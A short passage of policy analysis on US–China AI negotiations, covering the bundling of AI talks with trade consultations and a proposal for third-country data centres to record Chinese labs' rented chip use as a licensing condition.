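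Officials who already know each other could do the bargaining. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during their trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Bessent handles both trade and AI for the United States. Handling them together makes it easier to exchange chips for restraint, but it also means the next tariff dispute could disrupt any AI agreement.

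The rule on remote access might give third countries a new role as monitors. A data centre in a third country can record how many chips a Chinese lab rents and for how long, and Washington could make such records a condition of a licence. The host country would then know a good deal about the pace of Chinese training. It would learn little about American labs, which do most of their computing at home, so Beijing would see the arrangement as surveillance unless American data centres kept the same records and someone China trusted could inspect them.
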